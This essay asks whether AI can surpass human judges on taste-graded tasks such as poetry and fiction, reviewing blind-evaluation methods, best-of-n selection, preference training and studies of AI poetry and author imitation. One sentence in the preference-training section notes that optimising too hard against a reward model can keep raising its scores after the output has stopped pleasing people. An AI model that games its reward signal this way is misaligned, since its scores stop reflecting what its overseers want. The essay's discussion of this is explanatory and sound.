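# Can AI Exceed Human Judges' Own Standards on Tasks Graded by Taste?

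## What would it mean to exceed judges whose taste sets the grade?

A taste-graded task is one in which human judgment or response decides whether the work succeeds, and no independent check can overrule it. Poetry is the standard example, since a poem is good if readers find it good. Fiction, pictures, jokes, comforting replies and attempts at persuasion work in roughly the same way. Every such task has a maker, the person or AI system that produces the work, and a judge, the person whose rating, choice or reaction decides how well the maker did.

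AI systems now compete with people in fields graded by taste, and judges often score the AI's work higher when researchers hide who made each piece. If human taste is the standard, an AI can presumably meet it, but it is hard to see what exceeding it would mean.

The rules of chess, rather than a judge's taste, determine who wins, so a spectator can tell who won without understanding the moves. Engines have beaten the best human players for decades, and those wins count whether or not anyone admires the moves. Similarly, a program can check each step of a formal proof, so a proof can be verified even if it is longer and stranger than anything a mathematician would write.

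AI researchers make much the same distinction. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when there is a definitive right answer to compare against, as in mathematics or running code, and cites aesthetics and creativity as non-verifiable. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which sets out rules for test tasks, advises rejecting any task that is graded subjectively, such as a request to make a game more fun.

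Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the information the prompt carries about the wanted output, divided by the total uncertainty in that output. For a formal proof the ceiling is 1. For creative writing it stays below 1 however much context the model gets, because part of what makes an output right depends on the reader and the cultural moment and has no fixed value. The ceiling limits how reliably a maker can produce the particular output somebody wanted, and nothing in the derivation makes the gap smaller for a person who gets the same prompt and knows no more about the reader. It therefore doesn't prove that machines will never excel at poetry.

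A single field can include both questions that can be checked and questions of taste. In mathematics, a checker can decide whether a proof is valid, but whether it is a nice proof is a matter of taste. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a domain creative when people such as editors, juries and voters decide what a work is worth, and even mathematics partly fits that definition. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, automatic correctness checks were little better than guessing at predicting which answers people accepted. Criteria such as a brief and clear argument did somewhat better.

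### Three things "exceed" can mean

Much of the puzzle comes from running three claims together. Someone who thinks an AI exceeds its human judges at poetry could mean any of these:

- (a) the same judges rate its poems above the best human poems;
- (b) its poems are better than anything the judges could write themselves;
- (c) its poems are better than the judges' ratings can register.

Outscoring the best human work, claim (a), is possible in principle. Suppose a panel marks poems out of 10, and the best human poem it has ever read averages 7.8. The panel's taste sets the scale, but humans may not have reached the top of it, so a new poem could average 8.3 and beat the record. Human writers do this whenever a new book displaces an old favourite. Experiments can test whether a machine can do it too, but comparing an AI with students or paid volunteers tests a weaker claim than whether it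 can outscore the best human work.

Claim (b), making what the judges could not make, is usually true of the work an audience judges. Diners send back dishes they could not cook, and critics and readers can appreciate writers more talented than they are. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) cites the psychologist David Perkins's remark that for most people "critical abilities are more advanced than productive abilities".

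Spangher and colleagues, however, speculate that AI may never surpass humans in creative writing, because so much of what readers respond to is something they share but cannot put into words. In creative writing and academic peer review, the two worst cases, the criteria the researchers could state missed 34 to 39% of the predictable shared preference. But they measured that unstated part by training a language model on texts and people's verdicts and seeing how much it predicted beyond the written criteria. So a machine had already learned that much of it, at least for judging texts. They also argue that in creative writing, humour and music, the speaker matters more than the words. That may well be true, but a blind test deliberately hides who the speaker is.

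Claim (c) is a different kind of claim. Suppose the panel gives two poems 9.5 each and somebody insists that one is better. If "better" only means "rated higher by this panel", the claim contradicts itself. It makes sense only if the judges have a standard for what is good that can differ from the ratings they give on a particular day. A mild version is easy to accept. A tired judge skims a difficult poem and gives it a 5, but would have given it an 8 on a second reading. The strong version, that a poem could be better than its judges could tell however rested and attentive they were, is much harder to accept.

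In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the two men would have had the finer palates even if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. People with finer taste in poems are usually in that position, because there is no physical evidence to find. Even in the wine story, the key proves only that the leather was there, not that a hint of leather makes wine worse, which is the part of the judgment that corresponds to taste.

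### Evidence of quality, or quality itself

The three claims reflect a disagreement about what a rating is. Ratings of a poem could be evidence of its quality, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, in which case they can be wrong. Or they could determine its quality, as votes determine who wins an election.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes three philosophical positions on values such as funniness. Robust realists hold that a joke is funny regardless of what anyone feels, much as a tennis ball is round, and that amusement, when it works well, detects this. Dispositionalists hold that the funny is whatever amuses normal people in standard conditions. Fitting attitude theorists take a middle position, agreeing that nobody could explain funniness without mentioning amusement but holding that even normal people in standard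 conditions can laugh at something that does not merit it.

Psychologists who study creativity have the same disagreement, though they mostly don't remark on it. Their standard instrument is the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people with experience of a field independently rate a batch of work. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, trace it to Teresa Amabile, who proposed that a product is as creative as suitable observers, judging separately, agree it is. Under this proposal, the judges' agreement determines how creative the product is. Kaufman and colleagues likewise call experts the final arbiters of what is creative in a domain. Yet on the same page they warn that expert judges may use inappropriate standards or have a biased agenda. This seems to conflict with calling experts final arbiters, because the warning makes sense only if a rating is evidence of something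 other than the judges' opinion.

Perhaps the answer varies with the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) follows Immanuel Kant in separating the agreeable from the beautiful. If one person enjoys Canary wine and another does not, neither is mistaken, and a majority cannot be wrong about what tastes nice. But on this view, someone who gets nothing out of Shakespeare's sonnets is missing something, and a majority could miss it too. Some experimental philosophers dispute that people really think this way, since survey respondents often deny that judgments of beauty are right or wrong. The entry replies that the same people still argue about music and furniture as if some judgments were better than others, and that survey answers reveal little about how people actually judge. The first point is fair, but the second is a bit convenient, because it is hard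 to say what survey result could count against it.

If ratings constitute quality, an AI that outscores every human is better than every human, however it got the score. Claim (c) then cannot hold unless we replace the actual judges with imagined ones who are better informed and less biased. If ratings are instead evidence of quality, a work can be better or worse than its score.

### How a blind evaluation works

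The evidence that AI outscores people comes mostly from blind evaluations, in which the organisers do not tell the judges whether a person or an AI made each work. The organisers collect work from both, ideally on the same brief, and remove anything that identifies the source, since knowing who made a work may change how much people like it.

Judges can answer on a rating scale. Kaufman and colleagues asked theirs to rate the creativity of short science-fiction poems from 1 to 6, spreading the poems about evenly over the scale. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used scales for supportive messages, with questions such as how far a reply would make the other person feel understood. The weakness of scales is that people use them differently. The published poets in the Kaufman experiment gave the poems an average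 of 3.09 and the students gave them 4.47, so a poet would probably have given a 3 to a poem that a student rated 4.

Forced choice, in which a judge sees two works side by side and must pick one, avoids this problem. The AI's win rate is the share of these contests in which judges pick its work, and 50% means parity. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used this method in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, with passages of up to 450 words. Judges compared an AI's imitation of a well-known author with an imitation by a writer from a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programme. The expert judges were 28 MFA-trained readers, who never saw their own work, and the lay judges were 516 college-educated readers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. On every trial, the researchers randomised the order of the pairs and which passage appeared on the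 left, so that a habit of favouring whatever comes first could not help either side.

The rules for rating panels are similar. Cseh and Jeffries list Amabile's: judges should know the field, work independently, rate the items relative to one another, and each see them in a different random order. Independence matters because if the judges talk first, one confident judge can sway the others, and the panel then counts that judge's opinion several times.

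A win rate also measures only how often judges prefer a work, not by how much, so a slight edge that every judge notices produces a 100% win rate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used sevenfold oversampling of verdicts on creative writing to average out random variation, but still treated the resulting win rates as indicators rather than precise estimates, because the true order of quality among creative works is not always well defined.

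### Firm verdicts from judges who barely agree

Researchers usually report inter-rater agreement as well, meaning how far judges give the same verdicts beyond what chance would produce. The common measure is kappa. It takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

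Two people who choose the better item in each pair by tossing coins will agree half the time, which gives a kappa of 0. Two judges who agree on 55 pairs in 100 have a kappa of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. By one convention, values from 0.2 to 0.4 are fair, from 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, and above 0.6 substantial, though Kumar and colleagues concede that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. The experts who judged supportive messages in their study had a median kappa of 0.58. They agreed well on whether a message gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29).

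Lay readers agree with one another about literature far less than MFA readers do. When Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the AI models only written instructions and sample passages, the kappa for writing quality was 0.08 among lay readers and 0.41 among MFA readers. But as a group, the lay readers favoured the AI's writing by a margin far too large to be luck, so their low agreement doesn't show that they answered at random or that their verdict is worthless.

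Take an invented panel of 50 people who rate 100 poems, where the ratings of any two of them correlate at only 0.1. One way to picture this is that a tenth of the variation in each person's ratings comes from something they all share, and nine tenths from private taste, mood and inattention. Now average the 50 ratings of each poem. The shared part survives, because it pushes everyone's rating of a given poem in the same direction. The private parts mostly cancel, and their variance falls from 0.9 to 0.9/50, which is 0.018. The shared part is now 0.1 out of 0.118, or about 85% of the variation in the averages. That 0.85 is the panel's reliability, the correlation one would expect between its averages and those of a second panel of 50 people from the same population. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the general rule, for n judges whose ratings correlate at r:

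reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten such judges would reach only 0.53, and a hundred would reach 0.92.

In a forced-choice test, judges can favor the AI overall even if they agree on individual pairs no more often than chance predicts. If each judge has a 60% chance of picking the AI's poem in every pair, any two judges will agree on about 52% of pairs. That is the agreement expected by chance given their preference, so kappa is 0. Yet the AI would win about 600 of 1,000 independent choices, which coin tosses would almost never produce. Such data show which maker the judges prefer overall, but not which of its poems are good.

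A panel of judges can also be highly reliable and still disagree with experts. Kaufman and colleagues had 106 students and 10 published poets rate about 200 of the science-fiction poems. The student panel's reliability was 0.935 and the poets' was 0.832, but the students' was higher only because there were more of them. With ten students, it drops to 0.575. The figures imply that two students' ratings correlated at about 0.12, compared with about 0.33 for two poets. The two panels' average ratings correlated at just 0.216, and correcting for the unreliability of both panels raises that only to about 0.24, so noise can't explain the disagreement. Adding another thousand students would have made the students' ranking more repeatable but hardly any closer to the poets'.

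## How can a maker outscore every human on a scale set by humans?

Human work may not have reached the top of a panel's scale, so a maker can outscore every human without having better taste than the judges. It only has to be better than people at finding work the judges like, and AI systems can do that in several ways.

### Choosing is easier than making

Computer scientists have long asked whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, a question known as P versus NP. In a blog post, *P=NP and the Arts* (2005), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls someone asking his fellow theorist Steven Rudich why he thought the answer was no. Rudich replied, "I can recognize great music but I can't create great music." Fortnow thought that true artists would be safe from computers even if the answer were yes, because a program could only extrapolate from the works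 it had. In the comments, a reader who signed as Boaz suggested getting around this limit by learning the circuit Rudich uses to appreciate art, then searching for objects that satisfy it. AI developers now use a cruder version of this approach.

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The system writes n drafts, a selector scores them, and the judges see only the top one. If draft quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 drafts will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51 above, and the best of 200 will be 2.75 above, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

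Suppose an AI's average draft is one standard deviation worse than the average human piece, so about 84% of human pieces are better than that draft. The best of its 100 drafts will, on average, be −1 + 2.51 = 1.51 standard deviations above the human mean. If ten human writers submit one piece each, the best of the ten will average 1.54. So an AI that usually writes worse than most people, but always picks its best draft, roughly ties with the best of ten people.

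This calculation assumes that the AI's drafts vary in quality as much as human work does. If they vary only half as much, the best of 100 would be at 0.25, and the AI would need more than three million drafts to match the ten writers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, which would make a narrow spread in quality more likely. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

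The perfect selector is a bigger assumption. If the selector's scores correlate at r with the judges' scores, the expected gain is only r times what a perfect selector would give. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built a selector by training a model on AI paragraphs before and after professional writers had edited them. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts, and nine professional writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit the selector scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best, so choosing among the edits helped more than the editing.

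The selector agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons. Under the normal-distribution assumption, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5, which would halve the gain from 100 drafts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu say the results were far below expert quality. A general-purpose chatbot would have been a worse selector. On their benchmark of writing comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better passage only 41% of the time, and it did especially badly when one passage was written by a human and the other by AI.

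Human writers also throw drafts away, but they produce them slowly. In a 2023 experiment on product ideas for college students, GPT-4 produced 200 ideas in about 15 minutes, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen*, the paper on the experiment, reports that the average probability that consumers would buy the product was 40.4% for human ideas and 46.8% for GPT-4's. GPT-4's average rose to 49.3% when the researchers first showed it good examples.

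A lead in the average becomes a much larger lead among the top ideas, which are the ones that matter to anyone who keeps only the best. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that AI product ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10%. If the two pools were equally large and equally varied, an average lead of about one standard deviation would produce that ratio, with 17.5% of the AI's ideas and 2.5% of the human ones reaching the top 10%. But the AI's ideas were less novel, so buyers' enthusiasm did not measure everything one might want from an idea.

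### Averaging away personal mistakes

An AI can also beat individual people by combining what many of them would do. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, thinks this explains why judges often rate AI replies as more empathetic than human ones. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) compares the effect to the "wisdom of the crowd". In the classic example, from 1906, the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the actual weight.

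Suppose every comforting reply equals a shared ideal plus a personal error. One person gives too much advice, and another talks about her own divorce. If the errors are independent and about the same size, the average of n replies typically has an error 1/√n as large, so averaging 25 replies cuts it to a fifth. On a single dimension, such as how much advice to give, about one individual reply in eight would still be closer to the ideal than the average. But a reply can go wrong in many ways at once. With ten independent dimensions, only about one reply in 100,000 would be closer overall. The average could therefore beat almost everyone, provided the writers shared the same ideal and erred independently.

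A language model can do something like averaging many people's writing. During training it learns how likely people are to write each possible continuation. If it samples continuations at those rates, it makes mistakes as often as people do, and *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under its assumptions, such a model cannot outscore the best person it learned from. Lowering the model's temperature, a sampling setting, concentrates probability on the most likely options, which makes the sampling close to a majority vote. For example, if chess players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad ones, each bad move is played only 10% of the time. A model that samples moves at those rates plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time.

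Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models only on chess games between weak players. With the sampling temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers connect to a lack of diversity in its data.

A majority vote doesn't remove mistakes that people share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly because the simulated experts were wrong at random. Real non-experts, the researchers note, often hold the same misconceptions. If most people tell the bereaved that everything happens for a reason, the crowd's typical reply will include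 that line.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Thornton calls the AI's output "a synthesis of human empathy", no more superhuman than an average of people's guesses of a cow's weight. If he is right, the AI has beaten individuals one at a time by blending what people collectively write. A fairer opponent would be a group of people who pool their replies, and beating one person writing alone is weak evidence of how the AI would do against that group.

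This seems right as far as it goes, but Galton's average was still a better guess than most of the individual guesses. Likewise, a person in distress still gets a better reply, even if averaging produced it. The AI can also beat careful human writers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI replies averaged 4.06 for compassion, against 3.60 for a selected set of human replies. Many-sided averaging could produce a lead like that, but so could training on human ratings, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

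Averaging also works only when people's attempts scatter around the ideal. Comforting messages may well do so, but poems probably don't, since the typical poem is full of clichés and the best ones are far from typical. A majority vote would make a poem more typical, so to excel, a maker has to learn which departures from the norm the judges prefer.

### Pooling what people know but can't say

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out a more general model of how this might happen. Each question is a list of features, each feature has a weight, and the correct answer is the weighted sum. People learn about the weights from experience and write down some of what they believe, and the computer learns to predict what they write. Tom Cunningham, the model's creator, derives five ways for the computer to come out ahead:

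- Noise: people give inconsistent answers, and the computer can consistently give the average one.
- Specialisation: people tend to write about what they know, so the computer answers questions about insects like an entomologist and questions about water like a hydrologist.
- Interpolation: the computer combines pieces of knowledge that no single person holds.
- Priors: the computer starts from different assumptions and may notice a pattern that people overlooked.
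- Tacit knowledge: the computer learns from people's judgments what they know but cannot put into words.

Suppose two poets both know that a magazine's readers give rhymed, funny poems a 6. One has also learned that unrhymed, funny poems get a 7, and the other that rhymed, sad poems get an 8. Dropping the rhyme adds one point and replacing humour with sadness adds two, so a computer with both poets' notes predicts by interpolation that an unrhymed, sad poem, which neither poet has tried, will get a 9. This assumes that the two effects can be added together, and in real poems they often can't.

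Imitation can also fail in this model. If people record only part of what they have seen, the computer does worse than they do on anything outside the record. If they write about everything, including subjects they know little about, the computer learns a blend of good and bad guesses and does worse than each specialist in that specialist's field. Cunningham suggests that some genres of music or visual art might attract people who are unusually bad at them. An imitator would then learn to make worse work than an average person would. Abreu and colleagues prove a related condition for two experts in different fields: the better expert on a topic must also tend to write more about it than the other does.

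For taste, the important mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can tell whether a text is persuasive or a picture is pretty, but they can give only incomplete rules for making one. In the model, they judge with one set of weights and create with another, less accurate set. A computer that has seen enough of their judgments can learn the judging weights, then search for the work that scores highest on them.

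Cunningham ranks meanings of "superhuman" by how hard the comparison is. The computer might make smaller errors than people do on average, than their pooled answer, or than the best single person. The hardest standard is to beat the best person for each question on every question. In poetry, that would mean beating the finest elegist at elegies and the funniest limerick writer at limericks. He thinks cutting noise and combining expertise could meet every standard except the hardest, which would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. Thornton's argument explains how a computer could beat people one at a time, which is one of the easier standards.

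Cunningham also says that where human judgment defines the right answer, as with what a sentence means, human performance is a ceiling by definition. On tasks graded by taste, that ceiling applies only to judging, because no computer can be more accurate about a panel's verdict than the panel itself. It doesn't limit how well a computer can make the work being judged.

### Training directly on the verdicts

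Preference training puts this into practice. Developers show people pairs of outputs and record which one they prefer. They then fit a scoring model, usually called a reward model, which gives each output a score s. In the standard version the scores have to predict the choices by this formula:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, rising to 95% with a three-point lead. The AI then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the AI to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many rounds, the average draft scores higher on the judges' scale. Best-of-n selection doesn't change the AI, but it requires extra drafts for every request. Developers can also combine the two methods.

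Judges don't have to explain why they prefer an output, so the method can pick up taste they can't put into words. It also relies on forced choices, which *UniCreative* (2026) argues suit creative writing better than scores out of 10. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) applied the method to fiction, testing a reward model on 500 pairs of stories labelled by professional screenwriters and using it to train a story writer.

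Human verdicts are expensive, so developers often supplement them with AI judgments. *StoryAlign* (2026) assembled about 100,000 preference pairs for stories, of which only about 6,000 came entirely from human-written stories and readers' engagement with them. For some of the others, one language model wrote two stories and another picked the winner. A maker trained on such data is trained partly to match an AI's estimate of human taste. Even a reward model fitted only to human choices is approximate, and optimising too hard against it can keep raising the scores it gives after the output has stopped pleasing human judges.

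The method's early successes were on simpler tasks, such as summarisation. Cunningham cites work in which a model trained on people's evaluations of summaries produced summaries that judges preferred to human-written ones about 70% of the time. He adds that the raters had explicit criteria, while the human summarisers apparently had no incentive to meet them. The same worry applies to poetry. A model can be trained on thousands of verdicts, while most poets are not trying to maximise a panel's average rating, and this difference may explain some of the AI's lead.

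### Where the scale runs out

A rating scale has a maximum, so if the best human poem averages 9.5 out of 10, no rival can beat it by more than half a point, however good it is. Each extra draft also helps less than the one before. Going from 100 drafts to 200 raises the best one by only 0.24 standard deviations, and by Gwern's figures, even the best of ten billion drafts would be only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

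Disagreement among judges usually caps the average score below the top of the scale. Suppose half a panel gives spare poems a 9 and ornate poems a 3, and the other half does the reverse. Either kind averages 6. If the best compromise between the two styles gets 6.5 from everybody, no poem can average higher with this panel, even though every judge would give some poem a 9.

Preference training on pooled choices can miss the best compromise, because a choice records which work someone prefers but not by how much. Say 60 readers give poem A a 7 and poem B a 6, while 40 readers give A a 2 and B a 9. A wins the vote 60 to 40, though its average is 5.0 and B's is 7.2. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the usual methods as fitting a "mythical" representative user, and measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average by the average the trained system achieves. For a system that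 picked A, the result would be 7.2/5.0, or 1.44. Real choices are less misleading than this example, because people with weak preferences waver and their votes partly cancel. The problem may be modest in practice, since *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a follow-up paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner" (RLHF is the common abbreviation for this kind of training).

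Tailoring the work to each judge raises the highest average score a maker can reach. In the spare-and-ornate example, a maker that writes each judge the kind of poem that judge likes can average 9 instead of 6.5. Giving each judge their favourite work can never give a lower average than giving them all the same one. People tailor their work too, in wedding speeches and letters to friends, but no poet is going to write 500 poems for 500 readers. An AI can do so easily if it knows enough about each reader. This advantage doesn't show up in a blind evaluation where every judge reads the same poems.

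How much a maker can gain by tailoring work to a reader depends on why readers disagree. Suppose 10% of the variation in their ratings comes from shared taste, 50% from stable personal taste, and 40% from mood and inattention. Choosing the best of 100 drafts by shared taste alone raises a reader's expected rating by 2.51 × √0.1, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Choosing by shared and personal taste together raises it by 2.51 × √0.6, or about 1.9. If all the disagreement comes from mood and inattention, tailoring adds nothing.

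*Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings of each answer to 50 open-ended prompts, with 15 answers per prompt. It also collected 25 verdicts on each of 500 pairs of answers, and on some pairs the verdicts were split almost evenly across the options. These results show that people disagree, but not how much of the disagreement a maker could cater to. To measure that, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same answers again on another day.

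## Do blind readers rate AI poems and stories above human ones?

A widely reported 2024 test of AI poetry is now partly out of date because it used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used one-line prompts to ask the model for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer and William Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five poems it wrote for each poet, regardless of quality, and put them alongside five of the poet's own.

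In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read the ten poems that went with one poet and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time. Over 16,340 answers, that is too far below 50% to be chance, so the readers must have shared a mistaken idea of what AI poetry looks like. The five poems that readers least often judged to be human were all by real poets.

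In the second experiment, 696 other readers rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales for overall quality and 13 other traits. Some were told that human poets had written all the poems, some were told that an AI had, and the rest were told nothing, so only the last group was blind. Averaged over the three groups, the AI poems scored about one point higher than the human poems for overall quality. Originality was the only trait with no sign of an AI lead. The label had almost as large an effect on overall quality scores as who wrote the poems, with readers told "AI" scoring them about 0.8 points lower than readers told "human".

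A one-point lead is large on a seven-point scale, but it comes from only ten poems. Five were real poems and five were AI imitations, each of a different poet, so no poet's real work was compared with an imitation of it. Every AI poem outscored every human one. If the source made no difference, that would happen about once in 252 tries, so it probably wasn't chance. Still, five easier human poems might have closed much of the gap.

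### A critic reads the poems

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all 50 AI poems and thought they were dreadful. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he says they contain almost no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase. One is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another begins with a whole stanza of Emily Dickinson's. Of the 49 poems other than the Chaucer, 47 alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, and nearly all rhyme in the simplest patterns. Davis found no resemblance to the styles the model was supposed to copy, except that the Shakespeare imitations are sonnets.

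Davis also objects to the claim that readers cannot distinguish AI poems from human ones. He classifies a poem as AI-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a lone couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. This rule gets about 88% of the collection right. Davis made it up after seeing the answers, which the readers could not do, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a published anthology, so it isn't merely tailored to this collection. The readers failed because they did not know what to look for, and Davis expects they would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

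This criticism undermines the guessing experiment more than the rating experiment. A poem can be easy to identify and still be well liked, and Davis doesn't dispute that the readers liked these poems. He accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that people who rarely read poetry prefer poems they can understand straight away. About 90% of the readers in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year at most.

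Davis's complaint about the choice of poets is more serious for the ratings. Most of the ten were not writing for a mass audience, and he seems right that Longfellow, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. The result shows that an easy poem by a weak model can outscore a difficult one by a great poet, which counts as beating the best human poets only in a technical sense. It can't establish that casual readers prefer AI poetry to human poetry in general.

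Blind readers can pass over a great poem for a lesser one even when no AI is involved. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, who gave his students 13 unsigned poems and published their comments in 1929. The students praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and responded coolly to a sonnet by John Donne.

Davis's verdict on the poems is probably fair, but they came from an old model, GPT-3.5, with a one-line prompt, and nobody discarded the bad drafts. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about what a better model could write with more help.

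### A model that has studied one author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both the human writers and the AI much more material. The latest version of their paper, from March 2026, covers imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each human writer received 20 passages by the author being imitated, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new excerpt. The writers came from leading MFA programmes, earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. The same 28 people later served as the trained judges, so any bias in favour of the machine would be hard to explain.

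The AI competed in two ways. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions as the human writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the original passage. They left out the passages the contest was based on and checked that the models were not simply copying the books.

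The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. For writing quality, trained readers favoured the fine-tuned model with an odds ratio of 1.87. That sounds like 187 wins for every 100 losses, or a win rate of 65%. But the ratio compares the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt with the odds that a reader picks the human one, and in a two-way contest each of these is the reciprocal of the other. If p is the AI's win rate:

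odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

So the odds ratio is the square of the ordinary head-to-head odds. The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, which means 137 wins per 100 losses, or a win rate of 58%. The other results convert in the same way:

| AI's win rate | Trained readers, quality | Trained readers, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
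| Instructions and samples only | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

When the models had only instructions, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers modestly preferred the models' writing on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing. To judge style, readers saw the original author's passage beside the two imitations and said which was closer. The fine-tuned models did best on this question, which is unsurprising because they had trained on everything the author had published, while the human writers received 20 excerpts.

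The trained readers' verdict on quality is the most interesting result but also the least certain. It rests on 270 judgments: 30 AI excerpts were each compared with three human ones, and three trained readers judged each pair. Converted from odds ratios, the 95% confidence interval for how often they preferred the AI excerpt is about 52% to 63%, so the AI probably won, but possibly by a very small margin.

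In the paper, the fine-tuned excerpts also won more often than not for 28 of the 30 authors. That figure mostly reflects the general readers' taste, because it pools both kinds of reader and each pair had 21 general readers and only three trained ones.

### Why did the trained readers change sides?

The agreement figures suggest that trained readers saw a clear winner in most pairs, and that it was the AI's excerpt somewhat more often than the human's. The 58% win rate alone could also come from readers who saw hardly any difference. Trained readers' agreement on quality, measured by kappa, rose from 0.41 with the prompted models to 0.67 with the fine-tuned ones. At that kappa and win rate, two trained readers would agree on about 84% of pairs. Their agreement on style slipped from 0.58 to 0.54, despite the paper's claim that trained readers' agreement rose after fine-tuning. Among general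 readers, agreement stayed low, at 0.12 for quality and 0.26 for style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues think the reversal happened because fine-tuning removed the features that make AI prose recognisable, particularly its clichés. Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-written, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher a prompted excerpt's score, the less the trained readers liked it. General readers did not like high-scoring excerpts any less.

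In the researchers' analysis, however, the density of clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the trained readers' choices. Adding two other features of style raised that to about 25%, so most of what the trained readers disliked is still unidentified.

The test may not have been fully blind, because creative-writing graduates in the mid-2020s had probably seen a lot of ChatGPT prose and could have recognised it. If some judges marked the prompted excerpts down for being AI, then the 27% understates how good those excerpts were, and some of the rise to 58% would have come from the later excerpts being harder to recognise as AI. The researchers required two or three sentences of reasons for every choice, based on the text, which would discourage pure prejudice. But someone who dislikes a passage for sounding like a chatbot can easily find a sentence in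 it to criticise.

The distinction may be less sharp than it looks. A cliché is a fault because readers have seen it too often, and they have now seen the devices chatbots use most too often as well. A reader tired of those devices has a literary reason to mark them down, whoever wrote the passage.

### Bigger crowds

In March 2026 *The New York Times* published an online quiz that asked readers to compare human and AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and that 54% preferred the AI's writing. They cite the quiz as independent support for their findings.

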